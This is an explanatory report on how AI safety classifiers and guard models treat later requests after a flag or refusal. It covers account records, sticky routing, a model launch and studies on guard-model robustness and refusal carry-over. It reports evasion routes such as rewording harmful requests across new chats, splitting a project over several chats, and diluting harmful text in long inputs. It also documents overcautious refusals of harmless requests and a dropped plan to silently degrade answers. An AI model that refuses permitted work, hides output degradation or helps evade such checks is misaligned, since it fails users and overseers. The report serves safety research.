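Even if a classifier reads the whole conversation, a user can hide earlier requests from it by opening a new chat. If the system refuses a question about nerve agents, the user can reword it in a second chat, and then in a third. The classifier judges each conversation separately, so it cannot tell that one person has tried thirty times. The user could also split a harmful project across several chats, so that no single conversation contains a pattern to detect.

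Suppose each attempt to trick a classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1%, and the attacker needs a hundred accounts to get back to 63%. Real attacks also take many attempts. Anthropic's red-teamers needed more than 50,000 queries for each serious vulnerability they found in its older system, and presumably set off the classifiers many times.

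OpenAI gives a similar reason for using several kinds of protection, including account-level signals. Its view, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, is that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, Anthropic also looks for patterns broader than a single detection and warns or bans accounts for repeated violations.

None of this measures how much misuse a record helps catch, and an attacker can always open a new account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* advises developers to stop blocked users from doing so. Still, it is hard to fault the basic argument that someone whose requests have set off a classifier many times is, on average, a greater risk than someone whose requests never have, and that only a record kept after the conversation ends can show the difference.

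### What a record changes

Anthropic may temporarily apply stricter filters to repeat violators. It lifts the filters after "a period of no or few violations", though it doesn't specify how long. But stricter filters flag more messages. Suppose a toxicologist sends 200 harmless questions a week, and the ordinary filter flags 1% of them while the stricter one flags 5%. Under the stricter filter, the toxicologist's flags rise from two a week to ten. If Anthropic counts those flags as violations, the toxicologist may never have few enough for the stricter filter to be lifted.

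OpenAI has used users' records to change which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes its coding tool Codex in early 2026, classifiers rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Affected users could get the newer model back by joining a programme that verified their identity. OpenAI warned that the system might occasionally flag work unrelated to security. It also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

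At the time of GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI still had an account-level measure. If an account sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI might temporarily run additional checks on every request from the account to two of its models, "not only requests about cybersecurity or biology". It planned to apply these checks across Codex and ChatGPT. The checks might have delayed answers to unrelated requests, such as a question about roses from a programmer who had spent the morning looking for security holes.

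The current version of the same help article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions account-level checks. OpenAI may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

Checking every request is easier to defend than blocking them all. Attackers disguise their requests, so a company that checked only those that looked like hacking would miss some attacks. If the extra check is accurate, the rose grower still gets an answer, only slightly later. But each extra check could also block a harmless request by mistake.

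A record can also affect people who did not contribute to it. If a garden centre runs a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5 and a few customers keep asking it about nerve agents, OpenAI first returns an error and sends the garden centre a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the garden centre's access to GPT-5, so the chatbot also stops answering customers who have only asked about roses.

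Developers can reduce this risk by sending OpenAI a safety identifier, a coded label for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these labels because they let the company trace misuse to one person, making it less likely that everyone else will lose access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a whole organisation that uses models with strong hacking abilities without sending identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

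A user's record can also work in their favour. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, relaxes some restrictions for people and organisations it has approved. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, though it does not yet offer Opus 5.5 through the cybersecurity one.

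A favourable record can be wrong too. OpenAI removed Daybreak access from some individuals after a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but asked them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Approved users may still see safety messages.

### Routing after a refusal on Claude's API

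Sticky routing keeps a much narrower record, because it follows one conversation instead of a person. Suppose a developer has switched fallback on, and a user asks Claude Fable 5 how a pesticide affects the nerves. Fable's classifier declines the question, and Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus, which answers. Anthropic stores the conversation's fingerprint and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages.

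If the user asks about roses within the next hour, Anthropic recognises the conversation and sends the request straight to Opus without running Fable. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does this to avoid paying for an attempt it predicts would fail. It also warns developers that the system might try Fable again at any time.

This is carry-over even if Fable's classifier never reads the question about roses. Carry-over is normally the difference between two scores, g(h, x) and g(x), but here there may be no g(h, x) to measure. We can compare the decisions instead. If d is the model that receives the request, then

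d(x) = Fable and d(h, x) = Opus

where x is the rose question and h is the history. Anthropic made the record before the user had written x, so the content of x cannot have caused the difference.

The routing's prediction is reasonable for another question about the pesticide. It may even be correct for the rose question, since the pesticide question is still in the history and could trigger the classifier again. In that case the routing saves money by predicting the classifier's mistake. But if the classifier would have allowed the rose question, the routing is wrong, and nobody finds out because Fable never gets the request.

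Developers can also easily miss these turns in their logs. A reply normally contains a marker where one model takes over from another, but Anthropic explains that a turn that goes straight to the fallback model has no marker. If one declined question leads to nine more answers from Opus, a developer who counts markers will find one fallback instead of ten. Counting replies by the model named in each one gives the right total.

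According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, sticky routing at Fable's launch applied only to replies that arrived all at once. It now also applies to replies that appear as the model writes them, which most chat applications use.

In Claude's own apps, the switch can last longer than an hour because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The app displays a notice and labels the answer with the model's name, so the user at least knows about the change.

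### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. ilsoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reports that the company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to fall back to Opus 4.8. Within hours, users were complaining about false positives. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said standard cancer terminology had been enough to trigger the safeguards. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its author asked "What is protein?" the next day and was moved to a less capable model.

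These reports do not prove that Anthropic exceeded its 5% limit. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, the overall rate could still be below 5%, although biologists would find the product useless.

Several observers guessed that the system was judging the user's conversation history and profile as well as the prompt, according to ilsoftware.it. Anthropic had not published full technical details at the time. It now says that Fable's checks, like those on Opus 5, cover everything the model reads, which makes the guess about history more plausible. It has not confirmed the guess about profiles. The "account trust signals" mentioned earlier come from its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, which doesn't show what Fable's classifiers used in June.

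The protein question may not have involved carry-over. If the author asked it in a new chat with nothing in memory, the classifier simply got an easy question wrong. Earlier material about biology, if there was any, might have caused the mistake. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same question with and without that material while the classifier was still getting it wrong.

The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard. Anthropic had planned to make Fable's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that by the evening after the launch, Anthropic had dropped this plan and announced that it would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Fable also began to answer the protein question normally.

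Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August and now sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, a newer model than the one it used at launch. It still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with few false positives, and it now charges developers for those refusals even when the model has written nothing. In June it did not charge for such refusals. Mistaken refusals are rarer, but each may now cost more because a developer can pay for the refused question and again for the fallback model's answer.

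### When the flag is wrong

A wrong flag does limited damage if the system discards it, but a system that keeps a record can treat several wrong flags as a pattern. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless messages, and three flags in a month lead to stricter treatment. Someone who sends ten harmless messages a day has about a 0.05% chance of reaching three flags in a month, while someone who sends 100 a day has a 19% chance. A toxicologist who also sends 100 a day, in a field where false flags are ten times as common, is almost certain to reach three.

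So a count of flags depends on how much people write and what they write about, as well as on how dangerous they are. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which makes repeated flags look more informative than they are, because a classifier that misjudges one question about pesticides will probably misjudge the next. If the application keeps resending a flagged message, the same mistake could enter the record several times unless the company counts it only once.

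Stricter safeguards may fill users' records faster. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Some of those blocks will be mistakes, and the proportion of mistaken blocks matters more if each block also counts against the account.

Even an accurate record justifies only a limited change in how the classifier treats later requests, since a past flag hardly alters the risk of a question about roses. A company that suspends the account is at least judging the user openly. Quietly changing the filter's sensitivity is harder to justify, because the user sees a question blocked when the real reason may be something they asked last week.

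The companies offer several ways to end or challenge these measures. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how users can appeal bans, and OpenAI has a similar appeals process for warnings, suspensions and account closures.

| Measure | When it ends | What the user or developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sticky routing | After about an hour | Leave out the fallback setting |
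| Anthropic: stricter filters | After a period of few or no violations | Send feedback by email |
| Anthropic: ban | No fixed end | Log in and submit an appeal |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity limit on API access | After seven days | Ask support to restore access sooner |
| OpenAI: block on an end user's identifier | No fixed end | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier |
| OpenAI: temporary suspension | After a limited period | Use the appeal link in the email |

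Appeals against bans rarely succeed. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or roughly 3% of appeals. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports a success rate of about 3.3% in later figures. These numbers don't measure how often safety flags are wrong, because Anthropic also bans people for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have had a good case.

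To challenge a flag, people also need to know about it and what caused it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, sergeykomlev asks the company to identify the conversation or request behind each warning so that developers don't have to guess. One post cannot show how common the problem is, but the request is reasonable. Anthropic says it warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, but it doesn't promise to tell them when it applies stricter filters. A rose grower affected by such a filter might therefore keep rewording a question that didn't cause the problem.

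## How far added context changes the verdicts of guard models

Giving a classifier the whole conversation would not harm the rose grower if the classifier could ignore everything unrelated to roses. Several experiments have tested whether guard models can ignore irrelevant text, but the most useful one combined requests with encyclopedia passages, not with the user's earlier messages.

### Harmful requests with Wikipedia passages added

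She and her colleagues started with 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. For each request, they searched English Wikipedia for the five passages that best matched its words, then put the passages and the request into a single message. Chatbots that look things up before answering send their models similar messages.

Five guard models classified every request twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard. The other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers used as guard models by giving them Llama Guard's instructions.

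The passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and from 3% to 24% depending on the model. Of these flips, 72% were from right to wrong, meaning the guard model missed harm it had caught before. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, did worst. Its verdicts flipped on 24% of requests, and about nine in ten of those flips were mistakes.

The researchers also tested the guard models on 54,179 replies from eight assistants. Each guard model judged each reply twice, once with the plain request and once with the request and its passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The replies came with no correct labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the flips by hand and judged 64% to be mistakes. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on requests but the least stable on replies, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped.

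A single passage had most of the effect. When judging replies, GPT-oss-20B flipped its verdict 12.4% of the time with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by no more than 1.5 percentage points as passages were added. For some models, though, extra passages made a larger share of the flips mistakes. When Llama Guard 4 judged requests, 55% of its flips were mistakes with one passage and 95% were with ten.

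Even random passages flipped the models' verdicts. On requests, they caused fewer flips than relevant passages did for three models and more for the other two. A different search method reduced the number of flips in most cases, but many remained.

Some of this effect may come from the template that holds the passages. It includes an instruction to answer using only "your own knowledge and the following documents", whether the message has one passage or ten. The researchers compared these messages with plain requests, so their figure for one passage includes any effect of the template.

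### Harmless requests

The rose grower's request is harmless, so the second part of the study is more relevant here. The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, and about 14% of the verdicts flipped. This time only a third of the flips were mistakes. In the rest, the guard model wrongly flagged the request when it appeared alone but allowed it when the passages were added, so the passages reduced false positives overall.

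| Verdicts on requests, average of five guard models | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped when passages were added | 10.9% | About 14% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |
| Newly wrong, as a share of all requests | About 8% | About 5% |
| Newly right, as a share of all requests | About 3% | About 9% |

The last two rows are rough because they come from multiplying averages. They imply that the guard models missed about 5 percentage points more harm with the passages, but the study reports 7.3. Llama Guard 4 explains at least part of the gap because it had both the most flips and the highest share of mistakes.

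She and her colleagues conclude that harmless reference text makes guard models more likely to answer "safe", whatever the request. They suggest that guard models may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

If the style of the surrounding text matters, a question about nerve agents might push the guard model's verdict on the rose grower's question towards "unsafe", but if complexity matters, it might make the model more lenient. All the passages came from Wikipedia, so the experiment can't settle this. When *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added random, unrelated text to harmless prompts, assistants also refused them about as often as before or less often.

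The 5% of harmless requests that the guard models newly flagged are the study's closest match to the blocked rose question. But these requests came from test sets designed to catch overcautious models, so they sound dangerous, as would a gardener's question about how to kill everything in a flower bed. Many were probably close to the threshold before the context was added.

A guard model's probability of "unsafe" depends on the gap between its two logits, z_unsafe − z_safe. If the threshold is 0.5, the gap must rise by only 0.4 to flag a request that scores 0.4, but by 6.9 to flag one that scores 0.001. Extra text that pushes many borderline requests over the threshold might therefore never push a clearly harmless one over it, such as a question about pruning.

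Rewording tests are consistent with this. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. When a model had rated the original as safe with high confidence, its verdict flipped less than 1% of the time. In the ambiguous range, the rate was between 24% and 83%. These results show that small changes are unlikely to get the rose question blocked. They don't show that it would be allowed after a nerve-agent question, which is a much bigger change than a paraphrase.

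Guard models may be stricter when they judge replies. She and colleagues checked 200 flips by hand, covering both harmless and harmful requests, and 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", so added text doesn't always push the verdict towards "safe". Of the 50 flips on replies to harmless requests, 62% were mistakes. Those 50 included only ten flips per model, too few to say which models are most at risk.

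### Two attempts to make the verdicts steadier

She and her colleagues first tried letting the guard model reason for longer. With GPT-oss-120B set to high reasoning effort, the flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The share of its request flips that were mistakes also fell by 15.6 points, but the model still missed more harm with the passages than without them. GPT-oss-20B often used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

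The researchers then rewrote the instructions to warn the guard model that a message might contain retrieved passages, and to tell it to ignore them and judge only the user's request. Flip rates fell slightly for three of the five models on requests and for all five on replies. On requests, however, mistakes became a larger share of the flips for four of the five models.

Meta shows Llama Guard the conversation but asks it to judge "ONLY THE LAST" message. The study's original instructions contained the same words, but they couldn't exclude the passages, which were part of the last message. The rewritten instructions told the guard models to disregard the passages, but the models only partly did so.

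An old request might be easier for a guard model to disregard than a passage, because each turn in a conversation is labelled with its author. It could also be harder, because guard models are trained to detect content such as a question about nerve agents.

### Much longer inputs

Conversations can run to many thousands of words, far more than five Wikipedia passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful or harmless examples inside Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They first removed any Wikipedia passage that a panel of guard models had flagged. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 sets of results.

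Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful examples that the guard models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless examples they correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 points. Individual models varied a great deal.

| Guard model | Harmful examples caught, 256 words | Harmful examples caught, 32,768 words | Harmless examples counted as flagged, 256 words | Harmless examples counted as flagged, 32,768 words |
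|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78% | 17% | 14% | 46% |

The high false-positive rates for WildGuard and Nemotron Guard V3 are misleading because, at the longest context length, more than a third of their outputs were unreadable and the researchers counted each of these as a wrong answer. But a company that blocked every message with an unreadable verdict would still get these false positives, and might turn the rose grower away just because the chat was long.

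To test whether length itself caused the drop in detection, Chen and colleagues also padded the input with copies of the harmful example. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the padding was Wikipedia text. Most of the drop with Wikipedia text therefore came from diluting the harmful text with harmless text.

The researchers saw this dilution inside six of the models. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to its output. As the Wikipedia text grew, the weight on the harmful example fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank.

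She and her colleagues found that the amount of text made little difference, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference in length explains some of the conflict, since even ten of their passages are much shorter than 32,000 words. But in *LongGuard*, Llama Guard 3's detection rate had already dropped from 66% to 38% at about 1,000 words, roughly the length of five passages.

Placement probably matters too. In She and colleagues' template, the request comes last and has its own label. Chen and colleagues put their examples at five different positions and found that guard models missed more of those in the middle than at either end. On user prompts, the gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,000. The newest message in a chat also comes last, so a guard model should have less trouble finding the rose question than a message in the middle.

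*LongGuard* is more informative about the nerve-agent question. In its test, the correct answer is "unsafe" when a harmful example sits among harmless text. In the rose grower's chat, the same answer would mean the old request had triggered the guard model again. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with real chatbot conversations as the harmless text, and six guard models caught 69% of the harmful examples at 256 words and 27% at 32,768 words.

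So an old request may become less likely to trigger a guard model as harmless conversation builds up around it. The rose question would then be more likely to be flagged right after the refusal than late in a long chat. The test doesn't confirm this, because the guard models judged each text as a whole and had no later request to judge separately.

The topic of the filler also had a small effect. Guard models caught 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points more of the harmful examples when the surrounding Wikipedia text was on a similar subject than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text, even when harmless, keeps the model sensitive to risk. A dangerous-sounding topic may therefore make a guard model more likely to flag what comes next, but they measured the effect only on examples that really were harmful.

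Their most effective fix cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately and flags the whole input if any piece is flagged. On the inputs filled with real chats, this raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, from 47 to 71. But it would isolate the nerve-agent question in a short piece, where the guard model is most likely to catch it, and so block the rose grower's question too. The other fix, which increases the model's attention to the text that matters, raised the score to 59.

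### Detectors that read the assistant's internals

Extra text can also mislead classifiers other than guard models. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called GradSafe. It calculates how an assistant's parameters would have to change to make the assistant more likely to begin its answer with "Sure", then compares that change with the pattern typical of harmful requests.

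GradSafe was tested on single messages, on groups of several messages and on all the user's messages together. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and real chats as the harmless examples, it separated attacks from harmless chats best when it scored one message at a time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, it did best when it scored all the user's messages together, but it was hardly better than chance.

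In the same study, a threshold chosen using artificial harmless chats wrongly flagged more than 90% of real ones. The artificial chats were short and polished, and the detector gave each chat the score of its highest-scoring part, so longer chats had more chances to be flagged. The 90% figure therefore isn't a measure of carry-over.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a detector that reads the assistant's activations. The detector responded to 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless question on the same topic came first. This is another case where harmless context made harm slightly harder to detect. The result doesn't show how an earlier harmful question would affect the detector's response to a harmless one.

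### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have put an unrelated flagged request before a harmless one and measured a guard model's verdict on the harmless one. How often guard models would block the rose question is therefore unknown.

One reason may be that researchers often remove such conversations from their data. *SafeDream* (2026) had a model write harmless test conversations and replaced any in which a classifier flagged even one turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) excluded chats containing known unsafe keywords before measuring false alarms on about 1,000 real chats. The false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and its threshold. Both choices make sense for building a clean set of harmless conversations, but they leave out conversations like the rose grower's.

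Other studies test moderation systems but don't measure how earlier messages affect the verdicts on later ones. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten such systems on real conversations, but it counted an unsafe conversation as caught if any one message was flagged, so its results can't be used to measure this effect.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports how often harmless test cases ended in an unnecessary refusal. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and no guard model, the rate was 8.9%. Adding a guard model that checked only the user's prompts raised it to 22% with Llama Guard 3, 34% with Llama Guard 4 and 55% with gpt-oss-safeguard. Without verdicts on the same requests in a fresh chat, these figures cannot show how much of the increase came from earlier turns.

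The closest experiment, *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026), tested a whole product, ChatGPT. DeVilling ran 40 conversations by hand in the web interface in November 2025. In 30 of them, he uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. It refused, and refused again when he asked for a new version of the room. He then requested four unrelated images, including a coffee cup and an abstract pattern, and a short piece of Python code.

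ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests. In the ten control conversations, which began with the same image requests but had no photograph, it refused none of 40. It wrote the Python code every time, so whatever caused the refusals affected only images.

This closely resembles the rose grower's case, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the control conversations lacked both the photograph and the refusals, so the photograph alone might have caused the blocks. A better control would have included the same photograph with a request that ChatGPT would carry out.

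The paper's breakdown by time also has errors. It adds up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and it covers all 120 requests even though DeVilling says he didn't record times systematically in the first 20 conversations. These errors weaken his claim that the effect didn't fade over ten minutes, but they hardly affect the main result.

The experiment also cannot show which part of ChatGPT was responsible. A filter might have read the whole conversation, the system might have stored a flag, or the assistant itself might have declined. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT said the earlier requests were the reason, but this could be a guess, because an assistant may have no access to the workings of a separate filter.

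## How far an earlier refusal changes what an assistant refuses next

The most thorough experiment on how a refusal affects the response to the next request measured the assistant's own refusals, not blocks by a classifier, so it is only indirect evidence about the rose question.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every conversation ended with one of 60 requests for an unflattering opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Jordan kept only requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so these were borderline cases.

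Each model received each request ten times in each of four situations:

- in a fresh chat
- after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution
- after an extreme version of the same request
- after an extreme version of a request about a different type of institution

The extreme versions asked the model to rank every institution of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The models usually refused. Following up with a milder version of the same request is a persuasion technique and matters less here. The last situation is closer to the rose grower's, because the model refuses one request and the user then asks about something else.

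Two models from other companies classified each final reply without access to the earlier turns. Jordan counted a request as answered only if both models classified the reply as an answer.

| Model | Requests answered in a fresh chat | Change after a harmless related question | Change after an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | −18.5 points | +16.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | −3.7 | +0.3 |
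| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | −6.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | −15.6 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | −17.8 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | −34.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | −24.0 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | −10.5 | −11.8 |

After an unrelated refusal, five models answered significantly fewer requests, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered significantly more, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. Jordan measured the fresh-chat rates twice, and they differed by about 2 points at most, so most of these changes are too large to be random variation. (The table gives the second set of rates, but the changes after a harmless question use the first.)

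The rise for Opus 5 is harder to interpret because the model declined the extreme request in only 81% of these conversations. The other 19% contained no earlier refusal, and some of the rise may come from them.

### A harmless question also lowered the rate

The harmless question lowered the answer rate for all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Someone who had just asked what services advertising agencies offer was less likely to get an opinion about them than someone who had asked nothing beforehand.

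Part of the drop in answer rate after a refusal may come simply from having an earlier exchange. A single harmless question pushed the answer rates of Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro below 1%, so a refusal could hardly lower them further. GPT-5 mini answered 33.0% of requests after an unrelated refusal, but only 11.5% after a harmless question. Among the models whose rates still had much room to fall, only GPT-5.6 Sol answered fewer requests after the refusal (35.3%) than after the harmless question (41.0%).

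Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the refusal may not have caused the extra fall. The refused request was about a different subject from the final request, while the harmless question was about the same subject, so the change of subject could have caused the fall instead. Jordan points out that separating the two explanations would require a harmless question on an unrelated subject, which none of the four situations included.

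The "unrelated" requests also had a lot in common. One was for a ranking of funeral providers by honesty, and another was for the most complacent advertising agency. Both were requests for a harsh verdict on real organisations, so a model that declines the first has some reason to decline the second. Declining a request about nerve agents gives a model no such reason to decline one about roses.

Earlier turns probably affect an assistant's response to plainly harmless requests less than its response to borderline ones, as with guard models. After the harmless question, the odds that Gemini 3.1 Pro would answer fell by a factor of nearly 50. If the same factor applied to a gardening question that the model normally answers 999 times in 1,000, the model would refuse it about one time in 20 when it came second in a chat. Users would surely have noticed that.

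All 60 requests follow one English template, so the results may not hold for other borderline requests. The companies can also change eight of the nine models without renaming them, so a repeat of the experiment might test different versions.

### Requests from public test sets

A smaller test by Jordan gives better evidence that a refusal has an effect of its own. It used public test-set requests that a model had refused on some attempts and answered on others. These came from a pool in which most requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

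This time a harmless opening question made little difference, but a refused request lowered the answer rate on all five models that had at least 20 test requests. The falls were between about 6 and 28 percentage points, calculated by subtracting Jordan's published differences from one another. Opus 5 answered five fewer requests out of 30, although it had answered more after an unrelated refusal in the main experiment.

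These figures are rough, since each model responded to each request only once per situation. The refused request also came from the same test set and category as the one that followed, so some of this carry-over could be justified.

Jordan also cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) on automated attacks, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the assistant's first reply was a refusal. But assistants are more likely to refuse at the start if the attacker's goal is openly harmful, so the goal itself could explain both the first refusal and the later ones.

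Jordan excluded blocks made by the companies' classifiers, arguing that only the model's own refusals can depend on the conversation. This argument is doubtful for Opus 5, because Anthropic's checks on it also cover the earlier messages.

Jordan sent Opus 5 a set of 7,664 test prompts, each in a fresh chat. A classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. The test sets label 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless, although many were written to sound dangerous. Nothing came before the prompts, so these blocks can't show carry-over. But because blocks were about as common as refusals, an experiment on Opus 5 has to count the two separately.

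### Getting help after a refusal

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested whether users could undo a refusal by explaining what they wanted. They used 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and then explains that it is for a marketing course.

The researchers used a language model to simulate the user in 5,970 conversations with each of 14 assistants. For each request, they prepared a checklist averaging 18 items of information that would serve the harmless purpose, then measured how much of it the assistant supplied.

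| Situation | Lowest assistant | Average | Highest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 10.5% | 24% | 37.6% |
| Single reply, purpose stated at the start | 25.2% | 53% | 72.1% |
| Whole conversation, purpose explained later | 37.0% | 60% | 75.2% |
| Whole conversation, purpose never explained | 15.3% | 35% | 49.6% |

When the user explained the purpose later in the conversation, 13 of the 14 assistants supplied at least as much of the checklist as when the user stated it at the start. The comparison favours the longer conversations, because they contain several replies and an item counts if it appears in any of them. The result may therefore overstate how easy refusals are to undo.

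A single later reply in these conversations supplied about 32% of the checklist, compared with 53% for a single reply when the user gave the purpose at the start. The unhelpful first reply might have had a lasting effect, or later replies might supply less because they answer narrower questions and don't need to repeat earlier information. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Conversations whose first reply supplied 10 points more of the checklist ended with a total about 6 points higher on average. Some of that difference is automatic, because the total includes the first reply. Conversations that began with a flat refusal gained the most from an explanation, though they also had the most room to improve.

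The user's next message made a large difference. When the user explained their purpose, the assistant's reply supplied 16.4 points more of the checklist than its average reply. Asking again with the purpose included added 14.9 points, while challenging the refusal without adding information reduced the figure by 7.1 points.

Replies to brief acknowledgements such as "I see, okay" scored lowest, 16.1 points below average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so the reply doesn't need to contain much new information.

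In some of the conversations, users also switched to a related subject, which added 8.6 points. In the researchers' example, a user asks about impersonating Taylor Swift on Instagram, then asks what makes her posts distinctive. The gain shows that an unhelpful first reply didn't stop assistants from answering a safer question on the same theme. The researchers didn't ask the new question in a fresh chat, so we don't know whether assistants would have answered it better there.

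Explanations also led to more harmful replies. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% by the end, and with Qwen3-Next-80B it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Some of the increase is because an assistant has more chances to write something harmful in a longer conversation.

An attacker could give the same innocent explanation as an honest user, so an assistant has good reason to stay somewhat cautious after a suspicious request. But a cautious assistant can still help. Haiku 4.5 supplied about 30 points more of the checklist after explanations, with only a small rise in harmful replies.

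### Unrelated details about the user

Even an innocuous earlier message can affect refusals. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as one asking how people cheat on tests.

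GPT-3.5 refused political requests much more often when they conflicted with the politics in the user's biography. It refused 76% of conservative requests from users with liberal biographies, but 44% from users with conservative ones. For liberal requests, it refused 68% from users with conservative biographies and 40% from users with liberal ones.

Even a user's favourite American football team seemed to affect how often the assistant refused. Compared with fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, fans of the Los Angeles Chargers received 5% more refusals when they asked for censored information, 7% more for right-leaning political requests and 10% more for left-leaning ones. The team a user supports is irrelevant to these requests, just as a question about nerve agents is irrelevant to a later one about pruning.

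The football result is less secure than the political one. GPT-3.5 itself wrote the biographies in small sets, and an accidental feature of the Chargers set could have raised refusals for every kind of request. Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group and found that the choice of set could change how often the model refused to give censored information. They also tested fans of every team in the league, so some team was bound to get the most refusals.

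Later studies suggest that the effect of personal details depends heavily on the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models with 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim. The models had to play these personas, so the details described the model's role and not the user.

When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Newer models didn't refuse less in every family. Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time with a persona and almost never without one, while the older Gemma 7B hardly refused at all.

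On a logic task, where the persona should make no difference, models other than Llama 2 almost never refused. This again suggests that irrelevant context has the most effect when the material is already sensitive. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task explained so much of the variation.

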